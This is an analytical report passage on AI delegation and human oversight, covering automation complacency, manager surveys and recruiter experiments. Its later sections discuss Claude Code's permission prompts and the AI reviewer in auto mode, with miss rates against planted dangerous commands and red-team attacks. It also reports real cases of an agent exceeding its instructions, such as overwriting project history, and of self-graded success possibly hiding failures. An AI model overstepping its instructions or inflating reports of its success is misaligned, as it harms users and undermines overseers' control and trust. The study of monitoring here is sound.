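The table divides the paper's shares of use by 100 to correct an apparent slip. The paper gives average shares per task of 3.31 per cent for the first group and 2.45 per cent for the second, but 2,100 tasks at 3.31 per cent each would add up to almost 70 times all recorded use. The corrected figures fit the rest of the paper. Problem-solving tasks attract only slightly more use than their share of the tasks would suggest, though Agarwal and colleagues call the difference between the groups dramatic. A few very popular tasks account for much of even that difference. Five per cent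 of the tasks account for 59 per cent of the conversations, and the typical task in every group gets far less use than the group's average.

Several features of the study could hide a real link between scrutiny and delegation. Its sample contains only tasks with some recorded Claude use, about a fifth of the tasks in O*NET. If insurers never let Claude handle large payment approvals, the data would omit those approvals, which are the kind of closely watched, high-stakes tasks that would show the link most clearly. The supervision score is also one model's estimate, based on a one-sentence description, of how much oversight a task requires, not how much it received. And the need for supervision is one part of the study's measure of how routine a task is, so the finding that heavily used tasks are less routine can't show whether those tasks need more supervision or less.

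Another problem is that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). A request for a letter refusing a burst-pipe claim, for example, might be classified under a broad statement about writing correspondence. Such errors would exaggerate the use of AI for general tasks, understate its use for specialised ones, and probably pull most of the correlations towards zero. Together, these problems make the study weak evidence either that AI avoids unwatched tasks or that it favours them.

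### What managers say they would do

A survey experiment can show what employers intend, which usage data can't. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, most of them probably chief executives or board members. Every manager was asked to imagine that the firm needed extra capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. For about half of them, chosen at random, the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. For the rest, it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations or handling complex enquiries.

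The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, and how important it was for a person to critically review the AI's results. The estimates below account for differences between the firms and are based on 1,210 answers to the first question and 1,205 to the second.

| | Standardised work | Effect of complex work | 95% range for the effect |
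|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring | 3.21 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Importance of human review | 4.32 | +0.15 | +0.04 to +0.25 |

Managers are clearly less willing to use AI for complex work, but they value review only slightly more. The review rating had less room to rise, because it was already 4.32 out of 5 for standardised work. It rose about a fifth of the way to the top of the scale, while willingness to use AI fell about a quarter of the way to the bottom, so the two effects are closer in size than the raw changes are.

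Firms that used more types of AI application rated review as more important, by about 0.06 points for each additional type. This is only an association, and firms with more AI may have seen more of its mistakes, but it doesn't support the idea that firms enthusiastic about AI care less about checking it.

The managers' intentions run counter to the pattern in the Claude data, where repetitive tasks show slightly less use. The two are compatible, because chat logs record what employees choose to bring to a chatbot, while the managers were considering whether to use AI instead of hiring someone. Standardised work is also more likely to go through automated systems, which chat records miss, an explanation Agarwal and colleagues mention.

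Stated intentions can understate how often people use AI for simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group did short, simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, and could choose to use a chatbot. A separate group only said whether they would prefer to use one. The first group used AI more often than the second group's answers predicted. If managers also underestimate their use of AI for simple work, the real gap between standardised and complex tasks could be larger than 0.54 points, though answering a quiz question is very different from making a hiring decision.

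The experiment's bigger limitation for the question of oversight is that it didn't measure past scrutiny. The two descriptions differ in complexity, and probably also in stakes, in how easily someone could check the result and in how much review a trainee would have received. The managers could have been responding to any of these. They could also call review very important on a questionnaire without committing any resources to it, and Rost and Stephany didn't ask how many hours of review the firm would pay for.

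### Yes, no or neither

The tasks delegated first may also be the ones people watch least, since low stakes would explain both. An employer trying out a new tool will sensibly begin where mistakes do little harm, and will have had little reason to pay anyone to review that work. The managers' preference for using AI on standardised work fits this account, as does the model of Huang and colleagues, in which workers delegate more readily when they seldom face consequences for errors.

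Low-stakes tasks may not be lightly supervised. Juniors often do the standardised work, and supervisors check it because juniors are inexperienced. If AI takes over recurring enquiries from a trainee whose every reply was reviewed, the office has handed over one of its most closely watched tasks. The survey's contrast between fast food workers and software developers suggests this may be common.

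The case for answering no is that people can easily check the output of the tasks delegated first. Catalini and colleagues give this as the reason chat, images and short pieces of code came first. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a review of earlier research, likewise names three properties often found in tasks that AI could do or speed up: the work breaks into explicit steps, a person can direct the parts, and someone can check the output against clear rules, tests or known answers.

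That argument is strong for code that either runs or doesn't, and for pictures, which a person can accept or reject at a glance. It is less convincing for chat. A chatbot's explanation of a policy exclusion takes seconds to read, but checking it against the policy may take 20 minutes. People may have adopted chat early because its answers were quick to read and sounded right, which is nearly the opposite of being quick to verify. The argument is also about how hard work is to check, so it could hold even if the tasks delegated first were the ones people had watched least, since plenty of work that anyone could check in a minute has never had a checker.

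The third answer is that delegation follows neither scrutiny nor ease of checking, because people use AI most for complex work. The Claude data support this only slightly. People can also depend on AI for a task and still make the final decisions themselves. In the AI-assisted work that *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined, methods and parameters were most often chosen by a person from AI proposals, in 55.4 per cent of decisions. Across all decisions about methods and parameters, people made the final choice in 85.5 per cent and AI in 9.2 per cent. Among 151 tasks that participants said they could not have done without AI, people selected the final goal in 144. Selecting is limited oversight, however, since a person can pick the best of three proposals without noticing that all three rest on the same mistake.

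Some of the tasks delegated first may also be poorly watched because they are demanding, rather than because they are trivial. Ranjit and colleagues had 202 workers rate 171 tasks that they knew well, and the workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and autonomy. People with autonomy tend to have fewer supervisors looking at their work, as the example of software developers suggests. If AI moves first into the work of such trusted professionals, it may get little oversight there. The study bases its exposure measure on patents, so it shows where inventors have been active, not what employers have delegated. The possibility still deserves attention because errors in such work would be both unwatched and damaging.

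Of the three answers, "no" is the best supported for the first few years, if the question is how easy the tasks are to check. If the question is how closely people checked the tasks in the past, "yes" is plausible within ordinary office jobs, but it rests on inference. "Neither" has the most data behind it, but the effect is small and the sample leaves out tasks that nobody gives to AI.

### Ranking the clerk's six tasks

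The claims office shows that "yes" and "no" can both be right about the same job. Suppose the insurer hands over the clerk's six tasks in the order they first appeared: letters, data entry, summaries, coverage checks, claims decisions and negotiations. The table ranks these tasks by how much scrutiny they received in the past and by how hard they are to check. The ranks are illustrative and based on the earlier guesses about an insurer with ordinary controls.

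| Task | Order of handover | Past scrutiny (1 = least watched) | Difficulty of checking (1 = hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Entering data | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Summarising files | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Checking coverage | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deciding claims | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Negotiating disputes | 6 | 5 | 1 |

To compare two rankings, take the difference between a task's two ranks, call it d, square it, and add up the squares for all the tasks. With n tasks, the rank correlation is

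ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

The least-watched tasks tend to be handed to AI first. Between order of handover and past scrutiny, the rank differences are −1, −1, 2, 0, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Between order of handover and difficulty of checking, the rank differences are −4, −4, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Their squares add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/210, or −0.94. Rank 1 is the hardest task to check, so the negative correlation means that the tasks hardest to check tend to be handed over last.

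With only six tasks, a random order of handover would produce a correlation of at least 0.77 in about one office in 20. A single review rule can also change the result. Suppose a supervisor had always signed the letters. Letters would then be the fourth least-watched task, and data entry and coverage checks would move to second and third. The correlation between handover order and past scrutiny would fall from 0.77 to 0.54, even though AI took over the tasks in the same order.

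The correlation also depends mostly on the divide between the three clerical tasks and the three that need more judgement. Among the clerical tasks alone, it is −0.5, because summaries had the least scrutiny but were delegated third. The overall figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't help an insurer that has delegated only those three. It needs to know that summaries are the least watched of the three and the hardest to check, which it can see only from the individual ranks.

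Anyone who repeats the exercise for a real role should fill in the scrutiny column before looking at the order in which tasks were handed to AI. Otherwise, someone who already knows that AI drafts the letters may remember them as work that never got much attention.

### Easy to check but little checked

In the table, the least-watched tasks are mostly the easiest to check (the correlation between the last two columns is −0.71). Employers consider what a check would find as well as how easy it is to do, so tasks that are easier to check don't necessarily get more scrutiny.

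Spending a minute reading one of the clerk's letters costs the insurer about 40 cents at the median wage for clerks. If one letter in 200 contains an error and each error costs the insurer $40 to fix, reading every letter saves at most 20 cents a letter, so the insurer would be right not to do it. If AI made an error in one letter in 50, the same check would save up to 80 cents a letter and would be worth paying for. The check is equally easy in both cases, and the insurer skipped it in the first because the clerk was careful.

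Sometimes the person who did the task could also check it fastest, like a clerk who knew the claim and reread the letter. Work can also go unchecked because checking it is nobody's job. Two departments may each assume the other compares the database with the original forms, although either could do it in seconds.

An employer about to delegate a task needs to respond differently in each of these cases. If checking wasn't worth the money, the employer needs to redo that calculation using AI's error rate. If the person doing the task was also the checker, someone else now needs access to the file and enough time to use it. If responsibility was unclear, the employer only has to assign it. None of this helps much with summaries, which lacked a checker partly because checking one means reading the whole file.

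### What data would settle the question

A test would need four facts about each task in a job: how often someone checked it before AI arrived, how long a check takes, how well AI can do it, and when people began to delegate it. Without a measure of how well AI does each task, a researcher could conclude that people delegate letters first because they prefer to hand over unwatched work, when the reason could be that AI writes letters well. The data would also have to cover tasks that nobody has delegated yet, which the Claude data leave out.

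Some of this could be done without a new survey. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' form, field economists already record a job's tasks and, separately, how often someone checks the work. They could ask about checks for each task, though this would lengthen the interview. Splitting the least frequent category into "monthly", "yearly" and "never" would also help. Stakes can be rated for single tasks too, as in some training manuals for nuclear work, where each task is graded by the harm that doing it badly would cause.

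The survey's second wave, which ran from 2018 to 2023, mostly predates widespread chatbot use, so it could serve as a baseline for whole occupations. A researcher could compare its figures on how often employers check work with the adoption index of Bick and colleagues, which draws on a representative survey of workers rather than one company's customers. This would be an easy first test, but it would not show differences between the tasks within a job.

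Comparing workers who do the same task would be more revealing. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI for more than 40 per cent of the job tasks studied, counting each task separately, but at least half use it for fewer than 3 per cent. Many tasks therefore have sizeable groups of both users and non-users. If clerks whose letters go out unread turned to AI sooner than clerks whose supervisors read them, the difference could not come from how well AI writes letters, because the task is the same. It might still come from differences between the clerks, since supervisors tend to check experienced staff less.

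Studying a change in a review rule would avoid that problem. If an insurer raised the payment an adjuster can approve alone from $5,000 to $10,000, claims between those amounts would lose a reviewer, while claims just above $10,000 would keep theirs. The adjusters and the AI would stay the same. If adjusters then began to use AI more for the first group than for the second, the loss of scrutiny would be the most likely cause. Insurers change such limits from time to time and keep records of every claim, so some may already have the data for this test.

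## How checking changes after a task is handed over

When an insurer first hands coverage checks to AI, someone will probably compare each answer with the policy. After several hundred correct answers, the same person may only glance at them. How closely people watched a task before the handover therefore does not reliably predict how closely they will watch it a year later. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Recent experiments with AI suggest the same pattern, though some of the most quoted results are weaker than their summaries imply. Records of how people supervise AI agents are harder to interpret, because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often.

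### Why people check less when a system works well

The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals with process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated a process because a machine could run it better than an operator, then asked the operator to watch the machine. Drawing on laboratory studies of attention, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on armoured vehicle crews, likewise describes people as poorly suited to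 watching for infrequent signals.

The half-hour limit applies to people watching a dial, so it doesn't carry over directly to a clerk who reads AI's answers one at a time. But errors are rare in both jobs. If AI misreads one policy in 200 and the clerk checks 20 a day, the clerk will meet an error about every two working weeks. If AI improves to one misreading in 2,000, the clerk will meet one about every five months, and the correct answers in between will make checking seem pointless. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but errors in AI-written text are often hard to notice. A file summary that omits a crucial fact reads as smoothly as a complete one.

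Rare errors are easier to miss when people have other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental research and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Employers tend to create this situation because they usually hand over a task to free people for other work. A clerk who might review AI's coverage checks well as their only job probably won't do so while also answering the phone.

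Even someone with time to spare may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who must decide whether to interview a candidate and gains 1 point for a correct decision. AI's advice leaves the recruiter with a probability P that the candidate is good. The recruiter can act on that, or study the application at a cost of C, which in the model always reveals the right answer. Studying is worthwhile only if

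C < P < 1 − C.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of studying an application, C, is 0.1. If the advice leaves the recruiter 85 per cent sure, studying the application raises the chance of a correct decision by 15 points. That is worth 0.15, which is more than C, so the recruiter studies it and gets the answer right. If better AI leaves the recruiter 95 per cent sure, studying is worth only 0.05. The recruiter then follows the advice and is wrong once in 20 cases, so better AI has led to worse decisions.

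This reversal depends on the assumption that effort always succeeds. If studying gave the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, the recruiter would follow the advice in both cases, and the better AI would lead to better decisions. A similar mechanism appears in Huang and colleagues' model, where more accurate AI can cause a worker to switch to delegating everything unchecked.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

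Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged only the candidates' mathematical ability. The correct answers were known because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with AI that was right 100 per cent, about 85 per cent or about 75 per cent of the time, and those with AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, the first four of them without AI, and the remaining 32 counted. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an hourly rate that averaged about $40.

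Recruiters given an AI that was 75 per cent accurate judged candidates more accurately than those given one that was 85 per cent accurate. They also spent longer on the applications and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came from the more experienced recruiters.

However, "falling asleep" may not fully describe what went wrong. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The group with the weaker AI could only have done better if its members beat 85 per cent with much weaker advice, or if some recruiters with the better AI overruled it when it was right. In the second case, the employer would have got better decisions if those recruiters had accepted every recommendation. Overruling was certainly a problem with the perfect AI, where experienced recruiters got worse results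 by using their own judgement.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. This is a stronger claim than the one in Dell'Acqua's abstract, which compares only better and worse AI. The experiment took each recruiter about an hour, so it can't show whether attention keeps falling over months.

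Office workers report a similar tendency. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by a different Lee and colleagues. People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This is a correlation between two self-reports, and some of those people may have been confident because they were using AI for easy tasks that needed little thought.

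### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

The recruiters made one decision at a time and could see everything they needed. An agent can complete a whole project, and the person in charge may miss an error because they never understood how the agent did the work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with the same agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task taken from the company's hiring process.

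Participants were told that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute label. Working alone, the agent typically built the label from some columns of the data and then used the same columns to predict it. Suppose it defined people "likely to leave" as those who work more than 50 hours a week. A model given everyone's hours will predict that label almost perfectly, but it will have learned nothing about who leaves. The finished document looks impressive, with a reported accuracy of 90 per cent or more.

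Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed. Ma and colleagues classed four of them as experts, based on how the participants rated their own data science skills.

The researchers also rated how much each person led the work or left it to the agent. People who led more produced less complete work (correlation −0.59) but understood it better (0.73). Two designers handed in fully complete work but could answer none of the questions about how their models were built. Some of this trade-off comes from the half-hour limit. The hiring process itself allowed several days, enough time to both understand the work and finish it.

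According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Those who left the agent to build the model averaged 52 per cent for validity, against 62 per cent for those who steered it themselves. Most of the second group were experts, so expertise could explain the gap. A similar gap, between participants who understood their work well and those who didn't, was not statistically significant. The study's evidence that heavy delegators finished more and understood less is stronger than its evidence that they made more mistakes.

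Participants were also poor judges of their own involvement. Before the session, they rated on a five-point scale how much they usually led when working with AI. The 12 novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers later observed, while the experts' ratings were close on average. Part of the novices' gap may be because they rated themselves on their normal jobs but were observed on an unfamiliar task. An employer who relies on staff to report how closely they check AI should still watch some of the checking directly.

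People can also miss errors when they read closely. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how employees used a software tool. Seventy per cent noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the tool. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlations were practically zero. The first error was visible in the text alone, but finding the second required comparing the text with the numbers.

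### When managers think an "employee" did the work

People may also check a document differently depending on who or what they believe produced it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave human resources and finance managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 that the manager supervised, or a human employee called Alex. They assigned these descriptions at random, and the documents were identical.

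Across all 813 managers in the analysis, how the AI was described made no significant difference to any main outcome. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, therefore overstates the result by writing that managers review less carefully the moment they think of AI as a coworker. The effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. These managers made up 23 per cent of the 1,261 in the initial survey. The table gives the results for this group.

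| Outcome | Described as an AI tool | Change when described as an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Requested further review | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of planted errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. The score fell by 0.07 from 0.44, which is the 16 per cent decline quoted in news reports. It did not fall in the same way when managers thought a human employee had written the drafts.

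Wiles explained the mechanism to Dunham using the example of a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think Steve made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager's organisation already talks this way about an agent called Kevin.

Wiles interprets the extra requests for review as a way of passing the job to someone else. A more charitable explanation is that managers suspected their own reviews were poor. The experiment rewarded them for requesting further review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting it if they had caught most, so a manager with that suspicion was right to ask. In a real company, a second review would help only if the second reviewer checked more carefully than the first.

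The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If the 23 per cent held among the 813 managers, the group contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description. Organisations that put AI on their charts also differ from others. Wiles and colleagues checked managers' own use of AI, their industry and the size of their company, and found that none explained the pattern. They advise making one named person answerable for each agent's work, which is easy enough to be worth doing even if the effect turns out to be smaller.

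### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

These experiments lasted an hour or two. The best public evidence over longer periods is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

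One reading is that oversight weakens as users gain experience. Requiring approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but interrupting works only if the person is watching at the right moment. Even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought no one could watch a quiet display for more than half an hour. Among businesses that use Claude through the API, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

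Anthropic favours the other reading, that experienced users aim their oversight better. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse permission instead. An experienced user lets routine steps pass and intervenes when something looks wrong. In this view, people don't need to approve every action if they can step in when it matters. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so it may have counted some failures as successes.

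The interruption figures are inconclusive, partly because many interruptions have little to do with errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32 per cent of them. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and smaller shares happened because users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they correct Claude or give it missing information in only about 3 per cent of turns.

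Turns may also differ in length, so an experienced user could interrupt more often per turn than a new user but less often per action. If a new user's turns contained 10 actions each and an experienced user's contained 30, five interruptions per 100 turns would be 5 per 1,000 actions for the new user, and nine per 100 turns would be 3 per 1,000 actions for the experienced user.

The two groups probably also contain different kinds of people. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that the original settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

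To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to know what share of Claude's errors people catch before the errors do harm. They could search past sessions for wrong steps and count how many the user stopped in time, comparing new and experienced users on similar tasks. If experienced users choose better when to interrupt, their interruptions should cluster soon after wrong steps, and they should catch at least as many serious errors as new users do. If their oversight is weaker, more errors should remain in the finished work. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change or the less trusting ones stop using Claude. The answer may differ outside software.

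### Where the 97 per cent figure comes from

People often support the "weaker oversight" reading by saying that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), not the February study. The post, published in August, announced that AI would take over most of these approvals by default. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* presented that figure alongside the February findings. Neither Anthropic post explains which users or dates its percentage covers, so the rise from 93 to 97 may not mean that people became less careful.

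A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of the actions Claude proposes are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which means many of them read what it shows them when there is a real choice to make.

A better test of checking is whether people refuse a dangerous action. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

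This is strong evidence that repeated prompts wear down attention, but it has limits. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people whose files were at risk might look harder. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also testing the case for its own product, but the 13.6 per cent figure would have to be badly wrong for oversight to have been good.

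### When AI does the approving

In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless actions, such as reading a file, run without review. A second AI model decides whether Claude may take most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the command Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanation, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and the model reasons more carefully about any action that check flags. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user for approval.

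The table shows how much the reviewer missed in four tests. Anthropic ran the second and third several months before the others, on an earlier version.

| What the reviewer had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

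The real cases are the most informative, although the 17 per cent miss rate represents only about nine of 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. False alarms were rare, at about 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions. The careful second stage removed most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

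Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system's reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and that it interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. These figures show that the system seldom interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

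Whether AI approval is an improvement depends on what it replaces. The AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off, and any reviewer is an improvement for those users. Anthropic's engineers wrote in their earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every command. The August announcement still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

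The reviewer also judges only whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, not whether the work is correct. Claude can edit files within a project without any review by this second model. If an insurer used such a system to draft refusal letters, a letter based on a misreading of an exclusion would be an ordinary file edit, so someone would still have to check it.

### Would two AI systems miss the same errors?

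When one AI checks another's work, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first AI misreads the policy in 10 of every 1,000 coverage checks, and the second normally catches 90 per cent of such errors. If the two err independently, an average of one misreading gets through. But if five of the 10 come from an ambiguous exclusion that both systems misread in the same way, the second AI misses all five and catches 90 per cent of the rest, so an average of 5.5 get through. The second AI would still catch 90 per cent of errors in a test that didn't include that exclusion.

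In the study by Ma and colleagues, one participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent to confirm that its work met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks, and neither discovered that their model was predicting its own inputs. The second participant's question was part of the problem, because an agent can truthfully confirm that a worthless analysis contains every required section.

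Checking the work with a different company's model may not be enough. Ma and colleagues graded the notebooks with help from an OpenAI model, although participants had used a Claude agent. Human experts corrected 15 of the grader's 160 scores, mostly because it had missed this same flaw. The grader did find the flaw in other notebooks, so it missed only some of what the agent missed.

People and AI can also miss the same commands. Anthropic's AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers refused six of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the AI's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so keeping a person who clicks through prompts as a second safeguard adds very little.

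Developers can make the reviewer differ from the agent by showing the reviewer different information. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations and the content Claude reads from the reviewer. This also protects the reviewer from malicious instructions in a web page, but it means the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether Claude looked up a job number or invented it. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the user's project, so it can check what a script does before allowing it to run. Neither design helps much if both models misunderstand the user's request in the same way.

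An insurer could test for shared blind spots using errors that people have already found in its AI's past work. Invented errors are less useful because they tend to be the kind that someone has already thought of. However, the past errors include only those that somebody noticed. To find the rest, an examiner would have to decide a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing either system's answer, and then compare the results.

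## Whether enough people will be able to check

An examiner needs time and skill to decide a claim from the original documents without seeing AI's answer. Both could run short when employers hand execution to AI first. AI can produce letters and summaries faster than people can read them. If people learn to judge claims by working on them, an insurer that gives its junior work to AI may have too few good examiners in ten or fifteen years. Simple arithmetic shows how time could run short, but the evidence for a coming shortage of skill is disputed, partly because remote work and AI have affected many of the same jobs.

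### When output outgrows the people who check it

If software checks a fifth of an office's output and people can check half of the rest, Gan's formula puts the checked share at 60 per cent. That share falls to 40 per cent once output doubles. In an office that goes from 100 letters a day to 200, the number of unchecked letters triples, from 40 to 120.

This limit doesn't apply when software can do all of the checking, because it can examine 200 letters almost as easily as 100. The checked share then stays at 100 per cent whatever the volume. The table shows how much partial automation protects that share, assuming that, at the original volume, people can check half of what software can't.

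| Share software can check | Original output | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In practice, automated checking still needs people. Software can compare every payment with the approved amount, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone has programmed it to find. People also have to deal with whatever it flags. If it flags 2 per cent of letters, someone has to sort out two on a day with 100 letters and 20 on a day with 1,000.

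Two different kinds of checking can also produce a checked share of 60 per cent. In one office, software fully checks a fifth of the letters, and people read half of the others. In another, software checks the dates and amounts in every letter, which is a fifth of the checking each letter needs, and people do the remaining checks on half of the letters. Only 50 per cent of the second office's letters are fully checked, and this falls to 25 per cent after output doubles. Gan's definitions fit the second office better, so a manager who uses the formula should count full and partial checks separately.

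The limit matters only if output grows faster than the capacity to check it. The number of coverage decisions an insurer makes depends largely on events such as burst pipes and storms, which AI doesn't make more frequent. Summaries, emails and internal reports aren't limited in this way. But cutting staff has the same effect as increasing output. If an insurer lets half of its examiners go because AI now makes the first decision, human checking capacity halves and the checked share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, even if the number of claims stays the same.

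### Reviewing at a conference that grew twelvefold

Few organisations publish figures for both output and checking, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, posts its submissions and reviews online. Gan counted 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews rose even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper had about three reviews in 2019 and has had about four since 2021.

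Checking kept up when measured by the number of reviews, and the reviews themselves show only faint signs of strain. The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 439 by 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale, but most of that fall had happened by the 2023 conference, which is early for AI-written papers to have had much effect. Neither figure measures how carefully reviewers read the papers.

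A conference can also find checkers more easily than most organizations, because every paper comes with authors who could review someone else's. From 2025, ICLR required each submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. An insurer has no such source of checkers, because using AI to draft another thousand letters doesn't give it more clerks to check them. Even at a conference, the number of reviewers wouldn't keep up if AI let each author write several times as many papers.

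Gan also used the conference to examine whether reviews hold up better when results can be checked mechanically. About 12 per cent of submissions rest on proofs, which a reader must judge, and about 52 per cent rest on benchmark results, which a reviewer could in principle check by rerunning the code. Reviews of the benchmark papers held up no better than reviews of the proof papers. The correlation between a paper's review score and its later citations fell from 0.55 to 0.38 for proof papers and from 0.56 to 0.37 for benchmark papers.

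Gan's explanation is that reviewers read both kinds of paper but rerun neither, so software does almost none of the checking. Even when software could do a check, it helps only once somebody sets it up. The newest papers have had little time to collect citations, so the falling correlations aren't good evidence that reviewing got worse. They are useful only for comparing the two kinds of paper, and that comparison can't show whether reviewing is equally strained for both or not strained at all.

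### The missing junior loop

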